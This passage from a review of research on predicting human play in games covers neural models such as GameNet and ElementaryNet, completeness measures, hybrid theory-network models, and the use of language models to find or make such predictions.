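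Another reviewer suggested padding small games to a fixed size by repeating the last row and column, so that an ordinary network could handle any game up to that size. But the network would still have to learn from shuffled examples that the order of rows and columns doesn't matter, and the number of possible orderings grows very quickly with the size of the game.

A third reviewer feared that pooling would destroy strategic information. This worry seems misplaced, because each layer also receives the matrices in their original form. The reviewer also doubted that people treat all actions alike, even in a game as simple as the prisoner's dilemma. This objection is stronger, although it depends on what "alike" means. GameNet can give two actions very different probabilities if their payoffs differ, but it cannot use an action's name or position.

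Suppose two people each win $10 if both say "heads" or both say "tails", and nothing otherwise. Swapping the two words doesn't change the payoff table, so an equivariant network has to predict 50% for each word, even if nearly everyone says "heads". Hartford and colleagues note that they ignore any effects of the order in which people see the actions. Earlier experiments with strategically equivalent actions had suggested that presentation can matter, but GameNet could not learn such an effect from any amount of training data.

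According to Hartford and colleagues, the network also cannot identify dominated actions, those that give a lower payoff than some other action whatever the opponent does. In the example, B dominates M. To detect this, the network would have to compare the two rows column by column, but column pooling supplies only the highest payoff in each column, not the action it came from. Here the column maxima of 10, 25 and 18 come from T, B and T. They show that M is beaten in every column, but not that B beats it in all three. People sometimes choose dominated actions, so a model that cannot recognise them may still predict well, but knowing whether an action is dominated would probably help.

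GameNet covers only games in which two players choose once, at the same time. One reviewer complained that the submitted paper did not say what kinds of games were in the data, which made it hard to judge how well the method would work across competitive games, coordination games and social dilemmas. The main results are totals over all the games, so they do not show which games the network's advantage came from.

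### The missing steps of reasoning

Hartford and colleagues tested networks that used response layers to model between zero and three steps of reasoning about the other player. Each added step improved the fit to the training data, but surprisingly, the network with no steps predicted held-out play best. Every successful earlier model had included such steps, so the researchers concluded that GameNet derived its predictions from payoffs in a substantially different way. They still wanted to keep the response layers and hoped to find better ways to stop them from overfitting.

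The result may also have been fragile. According to one reviewer, a second response layer helped in the submitted draft, though further layers did not. In the published results, the second layer did not help.

Another reviewer found the result intriguing and wondered whether the subjects were really using a level-1 model, which involves one step of reasoning. GameNet could represent such a model even without response layers, which model reasoning steps explicitly. If a hidden unit passes on the row player's payoffs unchanged, the row totals in the example game are 31 for T, 25 for M and 48 for B. These are three times the expected payoffs against an opponent who chooses at random. With a weight of 0.2/3 on these totals, the softmax function gives 21%, 14% and 65%, exactly the prediction for a level-1 player with λ = 0.2.

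In the 2021 thesis, Hartford calls this an identifiability problem. The hidden layers and the response layers are each flexible enough to account for the data, so good predictions do not show which corresponds to what people are doing. Hartford thought separating the two would take carefully designed experiments. d'Eon and colleagues proved that the network's supposedly non-strategic layers can imitate a strategic player, then changed the network instead.

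## Separating strategic from non-strategic behaviour in the network

GameNet predicted best when it modelled everyone as level 0. The term "level 0" only describes what the designers intended the hidden layers to represent. If those layers can themselves work out what an opponent will do and respond to it, the result is no evidence that people don't reason this way, even though it seemed to count against behavioural game theory.

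### When is a rule strategic?

It is hard to tell whether a rule is strategic, because it may be strategic even if its wording never mentions beliefs. In the example game, maxmax picks B, but B is also the best response for a player who believes that the opponent will choose M. *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2018) points out that maxmax can always be described as a best response to some belief in this way. If a network learns its level-0 behaviour from data, the designer has to show that this behaviour is non-strategic for every possible setting of the weights.

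Their solution is to look at how a model's predictions depend on the payoffs. The definitions changed between versions of the paper, and d'Eon and colleagues use these. An action is ζ-dominant if its payoff is more than ζ higher than that of every other action, whatever the opponent does. A behavioural model is dominance responsive if, for some margin ζ, it always makes a ζ-dominant action the most likely choice. A model is weakly non-strategic if it cannot be written as a quantal response to any dominance-responsive model of the opponent.

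A strategic player, in this sense, responds to an opponent who would at least notice an overwhelmingly better option. A maxmax player is not strategic. If an experimenter cut all the opponent's payoffs from M by $100, the opponent would have a strong reason to avoid M, but a maxmax player would still choose B.

A level-1 player who responds to random play also counts as non-strategic, since this player's choice doesn't depend on the opponent's payoffs. GameNet's ability to reproduce such a player from row totals therefore doesn't show that its hidden layers are strategic. Level 1 becomes strategic when level 0 is a rule like maxmax, which depends on the opponent's payoffs.

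### A strategic player inside GameNet's hidden layers

d'Eon and colleagues proved that GameNet's hidden layers can represent exactly this kind of player, one who expects the opponent to follow maxmax and gives a quantal response. They did so by writing down the weights. The proof covers all games whose payoffs lie within a known range and differ from each other by at least a known gap.

The payoffs in the example game range from 0 to 25 cents, and the closest are 2 cents apart. The table shows what the network computes for each of the opponent's actions.

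| Step | Other plays T | Other plays M | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's highest possible payoff from this action | 18 | 20 | 25 |
| Highest of these three numbers | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Marker: 1 minus half the difference, or zero if negative | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Player's own payoffs from T, M and B, kept only where the marker is 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 18, 0, 15 |

Column pooling gives the first line and row pooling gives the second. Halving the difference works because the gap is 2 cents, so every action except the opponent's maxmax choice gets a marker of zero. For the last line, the network adds 25 times the marker to the player's own payoffs, subtracts 25 and turns negative numbers into zero. This leaves the payoffs in column B unchanged and makes all the others zero.

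The row totals are now 18, 0 and 15, which are the player's payoffs against an opponent who chooses B. With a precision of 0.2, the softmax function turns them into a quantal response with probabilities of 63% for T, 2% for M and 35% for B. If the opponent's highest payoff from T rose from 18 to 30 cents, the marker would move to column T and the totals would become 10, 5 and 8. The prediction would change even though the player's own payoffs had not.

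The published construction has three hidden layers with five units in total, whereas the final GameNet of 2016 had only two hidden layers. Two are enough for this construction as well, because its last two steps can be merged. For each column, the network can subtract a large multiple of the difference between the first two lines directly from the player's own payoffs, which gives a negative result everywhere except in the maxmax column.

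The theorem is about what the layers can compute, and it does not establish that the trained GameNet computed such things. But it undermines Hartford and colleagues' 2016 conclusion that GameNet must work substantially differently from earlier models because it did not need response layers. The hidden layers may have made the response layers redundant.

### One number for each outcome

A strategic player must track two payoffs for every outcome, the opponent's to predict their play and their own to choose a response. Wright and Leyton-Brown define a class of models, called elementary models, that cannot do this. An elementary model reduces the two payoffs for each outcome to a single number, called a potential, using the same function for every outcome. It then predicts play from the potentials alone, by any method.

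Most of the handmade heuristics for level-0 play fit this description. Maxmax, maxmin and minimax regret use only the player's own payoff, welfare uses the sum of the two players' payoffs, and fairness uses the difference between them.

The definition would exclude nothing if the potential, a single number, could encode both payoffs. If all payoffs are whole numbers below 100, for example, the formula 100 × own + other turns payoffs of 18 and 8 into 1,808, from which both can be recovered. This formula fails when payoffs are unrestricted, because 1,808 could also stand for 0 and 1,808, but more elaborate functions still work. The potential function must therefore be either dictatorial, which means it depends on only one player's payoff, or non-encoding. A non-encoding function gives the same potential for payoffs that are arbitrarily far apart, so the potential does not reveal either player's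 payoff even approximately.

The proof that elementary models are not strategic compares two games. In both, the player chooses U or D, and the payoffs are the same whatever the opponent does.

| Own action | Game 1: own payoff, other's payoff | Game 2: own payoff, other's payoff | Sum in both games |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 100, −100 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 100, −100 | 0 |

Every sum is zero, so a model that uses only the sums has to make the same prediction for both games. But U is better for the player in game 1 and D is better in game 2, so in at least one game the model gives the worse action a probability of 50% or more, even if the stakes are a million times as high. At such high stakes, a quantal response would almost never choose the worse action. A model that uses only the player's own payoff avoids this mistake, but it cannot account for the opponent's incentives.

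Wright and Leyton-Brown proved that no weighted average of elementary models is strategic. For example, if the sum-based model has a weight of 20% in the average, the average still gives the worse action a probability of at least 10% in one of the two games.

The restriction matters less in some classes of games. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player's own payoffs determine the opponent's, so an elementary model can even compute the equilibrium. Wright and Leyton-Brown still call such a model non-strategic because it would treat every game as zero-sum.

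### How ElementaryNet works

ElementaryNet is GameNet with this restriction built in. In the version with fixed potentials, d'Eon and colleagues use four functions of the player's own payoff x and the opponent's payoff y.

| Potential | Formula | Value when x = 18 and y = 8 | What it can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | x | 18 | Self-interest |
| Opponent's payoff | y | 8 | Altruism |
| Sum | x + y | 26 | Concern for total welfare |
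| Difference | x − y | 10 | Concern for fairness |

Each potential feeds its own response network, which has the same matrix units and pooling as GameNet's hidden layers but receives one matrix instead of two. ElementaryNet's level-0 prediction is a weighted average of the response networks' outputs. The response networks have to run separately because a single network that received both players' payoff matrices would be the same as GameNet.

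The other version uses potentials of the form θ₁x + θ₂y and learns the two coefficients of each from the data. If θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0.3, a cent for the opponent counts as much as 0.3 of a cent for the player. None of the four fixed potentials can express this weighting.

Linear potentials always meet Wright and Leyton-Brown's condition. If one coefficient is zero, the potential depends on only one player's payoff. Otherwise, for any d, increasing the player's own payoff by d and changing the opponent's by −d·θ₁/θ₂ leaves the potential unchanged. We can therefore always construct a pair of games like the two above, so ElementaryNet is non-strategic whatever weights it learns.

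This guarantee is about behaviour across all possible games. On a data set in which every payoff is a whole number below 100, the linear potential 100x + y preserves both payoffs, so a sufficiently complicated response network could recover them and behave strategically in those games. The theorem does not rule this out, though a small network is unlikely to learn to do it from a few hundred games.

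### Predictions with and without reasoning

d'Eon and colleagues tested ElementaryNet on the same twelve studies, and in the same way, as GameNet. Ten of the studies come from the earlier comparisons of hand-built models, and the other two are large experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each random division of the data, 60% of the games served for training, 20% for choosing among up to 36 settings of a model and 20% for measuring its error. The error depended heavily on which games fell into which group, so the researchers compared models on the same division and averaged the differences.

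Except where the table says otherwise, each network supplies the level-0 play for a quantal cognitive hierarchy, which adds the steps of reasoning.

| Model | Error on held-out games |
|---|---|
| Hierarchy with random level-0 play (two parameters) | Baseline |
| ElementaryNet alone, with no steps of reasoning | Significantly worse than the baseline |
| ElementaryNet, own payoff only | Much worse than the best model, and closer to the baseline |
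| ElementaryNet, four fixed potentials | Far better than with own payoff only, but not as good as the best |
| ElementaryNet, one learned potential | Joint best |
| GameNet | Joint best, statistically indistinguishable from ElementaryNet |

Restricting the hidden layers did not measurably reduce accuracy. It also reversed the puzzling result of 2016. Without any steps of reasoning, ElementaryNet predicts less accurately than even a model with two parameters. d'Eon and colleagues conclude that iterative reasoning is a good model of how their subjects behaved.

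That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. The experiment compared having the hierarchy with having no strategic component, and the hierarchy is the only part of ElementaryNet that can use the two players' payoffs separately. People might combine the payoffs in some other way. Wright and Leyton-Brown describe a player who picks at random among undominated actions, but looks for the highest total payoff if no action is dominated. This player does not consider what the opponent will do, but ElementaryNet without the hierarchy cannot represent the rule, because the player both avoids dominated actions and reacts to the opponent's payoffs. Some of the improvement from the hierarchy could come from such behaviour. The results show that people's choices depend on both players' payoffs in a way that no mixture of single-number rules captured well.

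The number of reasoning levels matters little. Versions that allow one or three levels do equally well, and both match a hierarchy with a Poisson distribution of levels. Two levels do worst, though still far better than the baseline. A three-level model can reproduce any two-level model by assigning no players to the third level, so the worse result with two levels probably comes from the training rather than from how people think.

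### Reading the fitted parts

Some of ElementaryNet's parameters have a clear meaning, such as the share of players at each level. Every fitted version with a hierarchy puts more than 70% of players at level 0, compared with 33% in the baseline. d'Eon and colleagues take this as a sign that most subjects use fairly rich non-strategic rules, which the baseline can only represent as clumsy strategic play.

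However, part of the difference may only be a change of label. A level-1 player in the baseline responds to random play and is non-strategic under the formal definition, so ElementaryNet can absorb these players into level 0. If 33% of players are at level 0 and the levels follow a Poisson distribution, another 37% are at level 1, for a total of 70%. The match with the higher figure could be a coincidence, but it means that figure is not good evidence that fewer people think about their opponents than the baseline implies.

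The comparison of potentials is more informative. A model restricted to the player's own payoffs at level 0 predicts much worse, so people seem to consider the opponent's payoffs even before they reason about what the opponent will do. Four fixed potentials, representing self-interest, altruism, welfare and fairness, also predict worse than a single learned combination of the two payoffs. This suggests that hand-made heuristics could improve if they weighed the two payoffs more finely, but it could also mean that four response networks overfit more easily than one.

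The response networks that follow the potentials can apply any rule their layers can express, and d'Eon and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are black boxes. The proof guarantees that the rule is not a quantal response to a sensible opponent, but it doesn't identify the rule. Two people who weigh payoffs the same way could still differ in whether they look for the best case, avoid the worst case or follow some other rule. D'Eon and colleagues propose studying the response networks on simple games, or restricting them further and checking whether the predictions get worse. They also suggest combining ElementaryNet with models in which a second network adjusts the noise in people's responses to each game.

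## Large experiments and models that combine networks with theory

If a network predicts people's choices better than a theory does, the theory has missed something, but the comparison does not show what. Researchers can look for it by studying the cases that only the network predicts correctly. They can also keep the theory, let a network set parts of it, and see which parts improve the predictions when set this way. Both methods work best with many varied games or gambles, so researchers began to run much larger experiments.

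### Learning from a theory's failures

In *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, Fudenberg and Liang (2019) first tried to predict the most common action in each of 86 symmetric 3 × 3 games from earlier studies. Level-1 play, the best response to an opponent who chooses at random, was correct in 62 games (72%). A decision tree, which learns a series of yes-or-no questions about a game, was right 77% of the time.

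Fudenberg and Liang then looked at the nine games that the tree got right and level 1 got wrong. In each one, people preferred an action with a slightly lower average payoff but less variation. In one game, an action paid 0, 35 or 100 points depending on the opponent's choice, and another paid 55, 40 or 20. The riskier action has the higher average (45 against 38), but 65% of people chose the safer one. They therefore raised every payoff to a power α before averaging, which makes large payoffs count for less when α is below 1. With their estimate of α = 0.625, the averages become 9.0 for the riskier action and 9.6 for the safer one, so the model now predicts the safer one. This extra parameter raised accuracy to 79%, slightly above the tree's.

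To find out what the improved theory, risk-averse level-1 play, still missed, Fudenberg and Liang generated payoff tables at random and kept 200 in which an algorithm predicted the theory would do badly. The theory predicted the most common action in only 38% of these games. A decision tree with two questions did much better, and its questions suggested a familiar rule, that people tend to play a Nash equilibrium if it is better for both players than every other equilibrium. Fudenberg and Liang then trained a hybrid model to choose between this rule and risk-averse level-1 play for each game. Across all 486 games, the hybrid was right 79% of the time, compared with 68% for risk-averse level 1 alone and 56% for the equilibrium rule alone.

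In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) ran the largest experiment on choices between gambles up to that time and wrote competing theories of risky choice as neural networks, so that gradient descent could fit each one. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths (2024), in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, explain that if a theory's assumptions match the patterns in the data, a network constrained by that theory will predict about as well as an unconstrained one and need less data to do so. A modified version of prospect theory passed this test. Prospect theory holds that people are more sensitive to losses than to gains and overestimate the chance of rare events. In the modified version, the strength of both tendencies depends on the gambles on offer.

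### Measuring completeness

It is hard to judge a theory by its accuracy alone. Predicting 55% of stock movements correctly would be a striking success, but the same score for the movements of planets would be terrible. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, therefore compare a model's improvement over a naive guess with the largest improvement anyone could achieve from the same information:

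completeness = (E_naive − E_model) / (E_naive − E_best),

where each E is an average prediction error. One of their data sets contains 359 games with three actions and no dominated ones. Random guessing gets 66% of individual choices wrong, a cognitive hierarchy model gets 49% wrong, and the lowest achievable error is 41%. The model's completeness is (0.66 − 0.49) / (0.66 − 0.41) = 68%. The lowest error is well above zero because people differ. If 60% of them choose one action in a game, any single prediction for that game is wrong at least 40% of the time.

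Fudenberg and colleagues estimated the lowest possible error with a lookup table. For each game, the table records the most common action in the training data and predicts it for the held-out choices in the same game. With enough choices per game, no model that uses only the payoffs can do better. But a lookup table cannot predict play in a new game, so this version of completeness measures how well a model describes games that people have already played.

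The score also depends on which games the researchers include. In 175 games where the level-1 action is much better than the others against random play, the same cognitive hierarchy model is 97% complete.

A very flexible model can score well on any data set, even if it explains nothing. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with a measure of restrictiveness. As *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes it, a model is less restrictive the better it can fit made-up data. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) builds a similar penalty for flexibility into completeness itself. The new measure takes into account all the predictions a theory allows, including poor ones, rather than scoring only its best-fitting version.

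### An experiment with 2,416 games

In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) used completeness to compare theories on a much larger set of games. They generated 1,208 games with two actions per player and payoffs between 1 and 50 points. Counting each game once from each player's side gives 2,416, about 17 times as many as in Wright and Leyton-Brown's pooled data. They recruited 4,900 people online, and the 4,673 who finished made 93,460 decisions. Each person played 20 games, with a new opponent every time and no feedback between games, so the choices reflect how people play a game for the first time.

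In most types of 2 × 2 game, at least one player has an action that is always better, so purely random payoffs would have produced mostly easy games. Zhu and colleagues therefore included more games in which neither player has such an action. They left out games without a pure-strategy equilibrium, in which players have to randomise.

Their benchmark is an ordinary network with three hidden layers of 300 units that takes the eight payoffs and predicts the share of people who choose each action. The order of the actions is much less of a problem than it was for GameNet, because a 2 × 2 game has only four orderings and the researchers could train the network on all of them.

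The theories they tested combine level-k reasoning with quantal response and risk aversion. With two actions, A and B, the quantal response formula becomes

p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−η·[EU(A) − EU(B)])),

where EU is the expected utility of an action. Zhu and colleagues often call η "noisiness", but it is a precision, like λ in the earlier models, so a higher η means less noise. They use two such parameters. η_self is the precision of the player's own choices, and η_other is the precision the player expects from the opponent.

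The game below comes from the experiment. Each cell gives the player's own payoff, then the opponent's.

| | Other plays C | Other plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses A | 17, 20 | 30, 7 |
| Player chooses B | 34, 2 | 15, 2 |

A level-2 player who is not risk averse imagines an opponent who expects random play. That opponent would therefore value C at 11 points on average and D at 4.5. If η_other is 0.1, the player expects the opponent to choose C with a probability of 66%, which makes A worth 21.5 points and B 27.5. The player then chooses A 35% of the time if η_self is 0.1, but only 5% if it is 0.5.

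### Letting noise vary between games

Traditional models use the same parameters for every game. Zhu and colleagues also built hybrids in which a network takes a game's payoffs as input and sets one or more parameters for that game, while the rest of the calculation follows the theory. By contrast, ElementaryNet learns the level-0 behaviour and keeps the precision fixed. The table shows how well some of the models predicted held-out games.

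| Model | Set by a network for each game | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Nothing | 22% |
| Level 1 with noise and risk aversion | Nothing | 82% |
| Level 2 with noise, a separate η_other and risk aversion | Nothing | 86% |
| Level 1 with noise and risk aversion | η_self | 91% |
| Level 2 with noise, a separate η_other and risk aversion | η_self and η_other | 96% |
| Mixture of levels 0 to 3, otherwise the same | η_self, η_other and the share of players at each level | 97% |
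| Network without a theory | The whole prediction | 100%, by definition |

The simple level-1 model's predictions of the share of people choosing A were typically off by about 15 percentage points, compared with about 10 for the level-2 hybrid, 9 for the unconstrained network and 30 for random guessing. The score for Nash equilibrium overstates its fit compared with the others. According to the 2024 preprint by Zhu and colleagues, the other scores average two measures of fit, R² and mean squared error, but the equilibrium score uses only R², which can be high even if a model's predictions are much too extreme. On mean squared error, equilibrium did worse than random guessing (0.163 against 0.088).

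Most of the hybrids' advantage came from η_self. A level-2 model in which only η_self varied between games reached 94%. Letting η_other vary too added only two points, and letting the depth of reasoning vary as well added one more. When only η_other varied, the score was 74%, lower than the 86% of the model with constant parameters, even though the network could have matched that model by giving every game the same η_other. The training probably went wrong, so the gap between 94% and 74% exaggerates how much more η_self matters.

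In the level-2 hybrid, η_self averaged 9.28 and η_other averaged 1.09. Taken literally, these estimates mean that people think their opponents respond to payoffs much less reliably than they themselves do. Wright and Leyton-Brown found a similar pattern when they fitted quantal level-k. They suspected that level-2 players actually expect a mixture of opponents, which could also explain the estimates here.

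### What makes a game complex

Zhu and colleagues thought that η_self varied because some games are harder than others. To find out which features make a game hard, they used a LASSO regression to predict −η_self from 18 features of the payoff table. The resulting formula is their complexity index, and its weights are comparable because the features are on a common scale.

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
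| Player's highest possible payoff minus the opponent's | 0.85 |
| An equilibrium that gives both players their highest payoff | −0.80 |
| Variation in the player's own payoffs | 0.40 |
| Steps of reasoning needed to reach a stable choice | 0.38 |
| Player's highest possible payoff | 0.30 |
| Excess dissimilarity | 0.28 |
| How far the payoffs are from those of a symmetric game | −0.09 |

Excess dissimilarity measures how much a player has to weigh advantages against disadvantages. In the example game, B is 17 points better than A if the opponent plays C and 15 points worse if the opponent plays D. The average size of these differences is 16, while the two actions' average payoffs differ by 1, so the excess dissimilarity is 15. It would be zero if the same action were better in both cases.

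If the complexity index measures difficulty, people should take longer over games with high scores. They did, with a correlation of 0.21 between a game's complexity and its typical response time. Zhu and colleagues then ran a preregistered follow-up in which 1,008 new participants played games from a new set of 500 and, after each choice, rated how certain they were that it was their best decision. Complexity correlated with both response time (0.23) and uncertainty (0.24). In the more complex games, people's choices also depended less on the difference in expected payoff.

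These correlations are clearly above zero but weak. A correlation of 0.24 means the index accounts for about 6% of the variation in uncertainty between games. The index also explains only a third of the variation in the η_self values it was built from, so it leaves most of what the network learned about noise unexplained.

Part of the index may also reflect the size of the payoffs rather than how hard a game is to think about. Three of the four largest positive weights, including the largest, belong to features that tend to increase when all of a player's own payoffs increase. Because η multiplies differences in utility, if payoffs double and behaviour stays the same, the fitted η tends to fall and the game looks more complex. The same effect could explain why choices in high-complexity games depend less on payoff differences. It less easily explains why people were slower and less certain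 in those games, so the response times and ratings are the better evidence that the index measures difficulty.

The hybrids remained accurate in the follow-up. With parameters from the main experiment, the level-2 model with constant parameters had a squared error of 0.016 on the new games, and the version with networks had 0.010. The participants came from the same online platform, so the follow-up tested the models on new games and new people, but not on a different population.

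### What a score of 97% means

Fudenberg and colleagues measured models against a lookup table that approximates the best possible prediction. Zhu and colleagues instead used one particular network as the benchmark, so a score of 100% means predicting as well as that network. A better network would lower every other model's score, and *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) points out that more data might too.

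A rough calculation suggests that this network left little room for improvement. About 39 people played each game, so the observed share choosing A differs by chance from the share in the wider population. Even a model that predicted the population share exactly would have a squared error of about 0.004. The network's error was 0.0073, and random guessing had an error of 0.0875. By this estimate, the network achieved about 96% of the possible improvement over random guessing, and the best hybrid about 94%.

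But that ceiling applies only to 2 × 2 games with a pure-strategy equilibrium. With two actions, a model predicts only one number per game, and the theory in the hybrids restricts that number loosely. In the example game, a level-2 player who is not risk averse prefers B for any positive values of η_self and η_other. By adjusting η_self, the network can give A any probability between 0% and 50%, so the theory determines only which action is more common. The hybrid's score of 96% is good evidence that level-2 reasoning usually identifies the more common action, but weaker evidence that people's errors follow the quantal response formula. Games with three or more actions would test the formula harder, because a single precision would have to account for several probabilities at once.

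### Searching for readable programs

A hybrid still contains networks that people cannot interpret. One remedy is to translate a trained network into a simple rule, but Reichman and colleagues argue that this can be computationally intractable. Finding an interpretable rule may be hard even when an accurate predictor is easy to find. Suppose people accept a car if it has enough of the attributes they care about. A computer can quickly find weights that reproduce their choices if each attribute can have any weight, but the search can take impractically long if every weight must be 0 or 1, so that the rule is a list of the attributes that matter.

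Large language models, which generate text and computer code, can be used to search among readable models from the start. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and the ones that score well are kept. The data came from an earlier experiment in which 411 people played rock-paper-scissors for 300 rounds against computer opponents with exploitable habits. Each candidate program takes the moves and result of the last round, updates its memory and returns probabilities for the player's next move. The search began with a program that always gives each move a probability of one-third, which is the equilibrium strategy.

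Wang and colleagues scored the programs on accuracy and simplicity. They measured accuracy by fitting each program's parameters to half of the data, calculating the likelihood of the choices in the other half, and then swapping the halves. They measured simplicity with a standard software measure based on the number of operations and variables in the code. On held-out games, the most accurate program predicted people's moves much better than an established type of learning model that the researchers had adapted to the task. It also did about as well as a recurrent neural network, which retains information from earlier rounds. They then looked for the simplest program that was almost as accurate as the best.

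The program they selected for people has two main parts. One is a table of how well each move has done after each combination of the two players' previous moves. The other counts how often the opponent has played rock, paper and scissors, and uses those counts to forecast their next move. The program also tends to repeat its own moves.

The researchers also had several language models play the same opponents and searched for programs that describe how the models play. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did, and the programs describing them also track which move the opponent tends to make after each move. This helps against an opponent who cycles through rock, paper and scissors, because each move depends on the last one. Simple counts don't help, since the opponent plays all three moves equally often. The program that describes people could still learn to beat this opponent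 from its table of payoffs, though probably more slowly.

Wang and colleagues regard the programs as hypotheses about how the players decide, supported by the programs' accuracy. The program for people describes an average player, so some of the 411 participants may have tracked their opponents' sequences even though the program does not.

In *Automated Human Strategic Behavior Modeling via Large Language Models*, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2026) search for formulas instead of code. In their system, AutoBM, a language model proposes a formula and explains what each term is supposed to represent. A second model turns the formula into a program, and the system fits its parameters to the data. The first model then reviews where the predictions went wrong and either recombines the useful terms or tries new ones. Each search produces about 200 formulas.

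Xie and colleagues compared AutoBM with hand-made models in three settings, measuring fit by average negative log-likelihood on held-out data. The last column shows how much more probability AutoBM's formula gave to a typical choice.

| Setting | Best hand-made model | AutoBM | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers in the ultimatum game | 5.954 | 5.306 | 1.9 |
| Moves in repeated rock-paper-scissors | 1.095 | 1.074 | 1.02 |
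| Bids in a double auction | 6.037 | 4.788 | 3.5 |

In rock-paper-scissors, AutoBM's formula picked the right move 44% of the time, compared with 36% for the best hand-made model, so the gain is larger than it looks. The large gain in the double auction, where buyers and sellers post offers at the same time, is partly due to weak competing models, because few researchers had modelled behaviour in that setting.

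In the ultimatum game, one player offers a share *a* of a sum *o*, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. AutoBM's best formula gives each offer a probability proportional to exp(u), where

u = θ₁(1 − a)o + θ₂ / (1 + exp(−θ₃(a − 0.5))) + θ₄(1 − |a − 0.5|^θ₅)·(ln(1 + o))^θ₆.

The first term favours keeping the money, and the last favours an even split, especially of large sums. The middle term increases with the offer. AutoBM labels it as pressure from the responder, who might refuse a low offer, but a proposer who simply liked being generous would also offer more. Data on offers alone cannot distinguish these two motives, so the formula's accuracy is evidence for its mathematical form but not for the explanation of each term.

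AutoBM's formula for rock-paper-scissors also differs from the program that Wang and colleagues found with AlphaEvolve. In the formula, people repeat recent moves, avoid overusing any one move and favour moves that have just won. The opponent's moves affect the prediction only by determining who won. The formula and the program may differ because they were fitted to different data, as the people in Wang and colleagues' study faced opponents whose habits were worth learning.

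AutoBM does not limit how complicated a formula can become, and its formula for auctions has six fitted parameters and several fixed constants. Xie and colleagues suggest scoring formulas for simplicity as well as accuracy, as Wang and colleagues did. Xie's team did not compare AutoBM with a neural network trained on the same data, so it is unclear how complete its formulas are.

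## Language models as predictors of human choices

AutoBM and AlphaEvolve use language models to write formulas and programs that predict people's choices. A language model can also make the predictions itself. Given any text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, where a token is a word or part of a word. If the text contains a game's instructions and stops where a player would answer, the probabilities of the possible answers predict how often players will choose each one. A researcher can read these probabilities directly, or run the model many times and count its answers.

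A language model takes as input the wording that people see rather than a payoff table, so it can be given a game with unfamiliar rules. It could also, in principle, predict that most people say "heads" when heads and tails have the same payoff, which GameNet cannot do.

The simplest method is prompting, in which researchers ask the model to answer as a participant and use no experimental data. They can also fine-tune the model, training it further on records of experiments so that it assigns higher probability to the choices people made. Or they can leave the model unchanged, write prompts that describe players according to a theory, and keep the mixture of prompts that best fits human data.

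### Putting a theory into the prompt

In the 11–20 game, which Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published in 2012, two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive that amount. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20 shekels. Requesting 20 is the natural level-0 choice because it guarantees the most money. A level-1 player requests 19, a level-2 player 18, and so on.

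Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, gave these instructions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and collected 1,000 answers. It chose 19 in 87% of them. Of the 108 students in the original experiment, only 12% chose 19, while 30% chose 18 and 32% chose 17. Manning and Horton measured the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p(a)·ln(p(a)/q(a)),

where p(a) is the share of people who chose action a and q(a) is the predicted share. It is zero for a perfect prediction, and here it was 2.7.

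They then wrote ten prompts describing different players, most of them defined by how many steps ahead they think. GPT-4o played the game 100 times with each prompt, writing out some reasoning before each answer. Finally, they used an optimiser to find the weights that brought the weighted average of the ten resulting distributions closest to the students' choices.

| Player described in the prompt | Weight |
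|---|---|
| Varies between levels 1, 2 and 3 | 46.9% |
| Varies between levels 0 and 5 | 33.9% |
| Picks randomly among the lower numbers | 11.4% |
| Level 0, takes the most guaranteed money | 6.5% |
| Varies between levels 0 and 4 | 1.3% |
| Five other prompts, including "You are Homo Economicus" | 0% |

If each simulated player chose equally often among the levels in its prompt, the predicted share for 18 shekels would be 0.469/3 + 0.339/6 + 0.013/5, or about 22%. In practice, GPT-4o determines how often each player picks each number. The actual mixture had a divergence of 0.3.

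A researcher could write down a mixture of levels for this game without a language model. The model becomes useful when the rules change and someone has to work out what a player at each level would do. Manning and Horton therefore tested the same weights on two variants that Arad and Rubinstein had also run, one of which made it almost free to undercut the other player. The divergences were 0.15 and 0.28, compared with 0.93 and 0.95 for GPT-4o without the prompts.

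These predictions are very sensitive to wording, and a researcher who tries enough prompts will find some that fit the data. Manning and Horton showed this with ten prompts of the form "You always pick 17". These fitted the original game perfectly when weighted by the students' choices, but they predicted the same distribution for both variants and did worse there than GPT-4o alone. Prompts naming historical figures fitted poorly even on the original game, although the optimiser gave Julius Caesar 89% of the weight. Researchers can guard against a chance fit by choosing the wording on one game and checking it on another that differs enough to reveal the problem.

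### Testing on games that nobody had played

GPT-4o's training text very probably includes Arad and Rubinstein's paper, so its predictions for their games could partly be recall. Without the prompts, the model did so badly that recall can't have helped much, but a prompt about levels of reasoning might lead it to recall the published results.

To rule this out, Manning and Horton varied the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rules for earning it, which produced 883,320 different games. In one, each player chooses a number from 5 to 14 and receives two points less than that number, and both get 10 more points if their numbers differ by exactly 6. Almost none of these games can have appeared in the training text. Months after fixing the weights, the researchers drew 1,500 games at random and, after exclusions, had choices from 4,249 people in 1,490 of them, about three people per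 game.

The first column of figures below shows how much more probability the weighted agents gave to a typical human choice than each alternative method did. The second, which follows from the first, compares every method with one that gives all options the same probability.

| Method | Agents' advantage | Compared with equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with theory-based prompts | – | 1.22 |
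| Equal probabilities | 1.22 | 1 |
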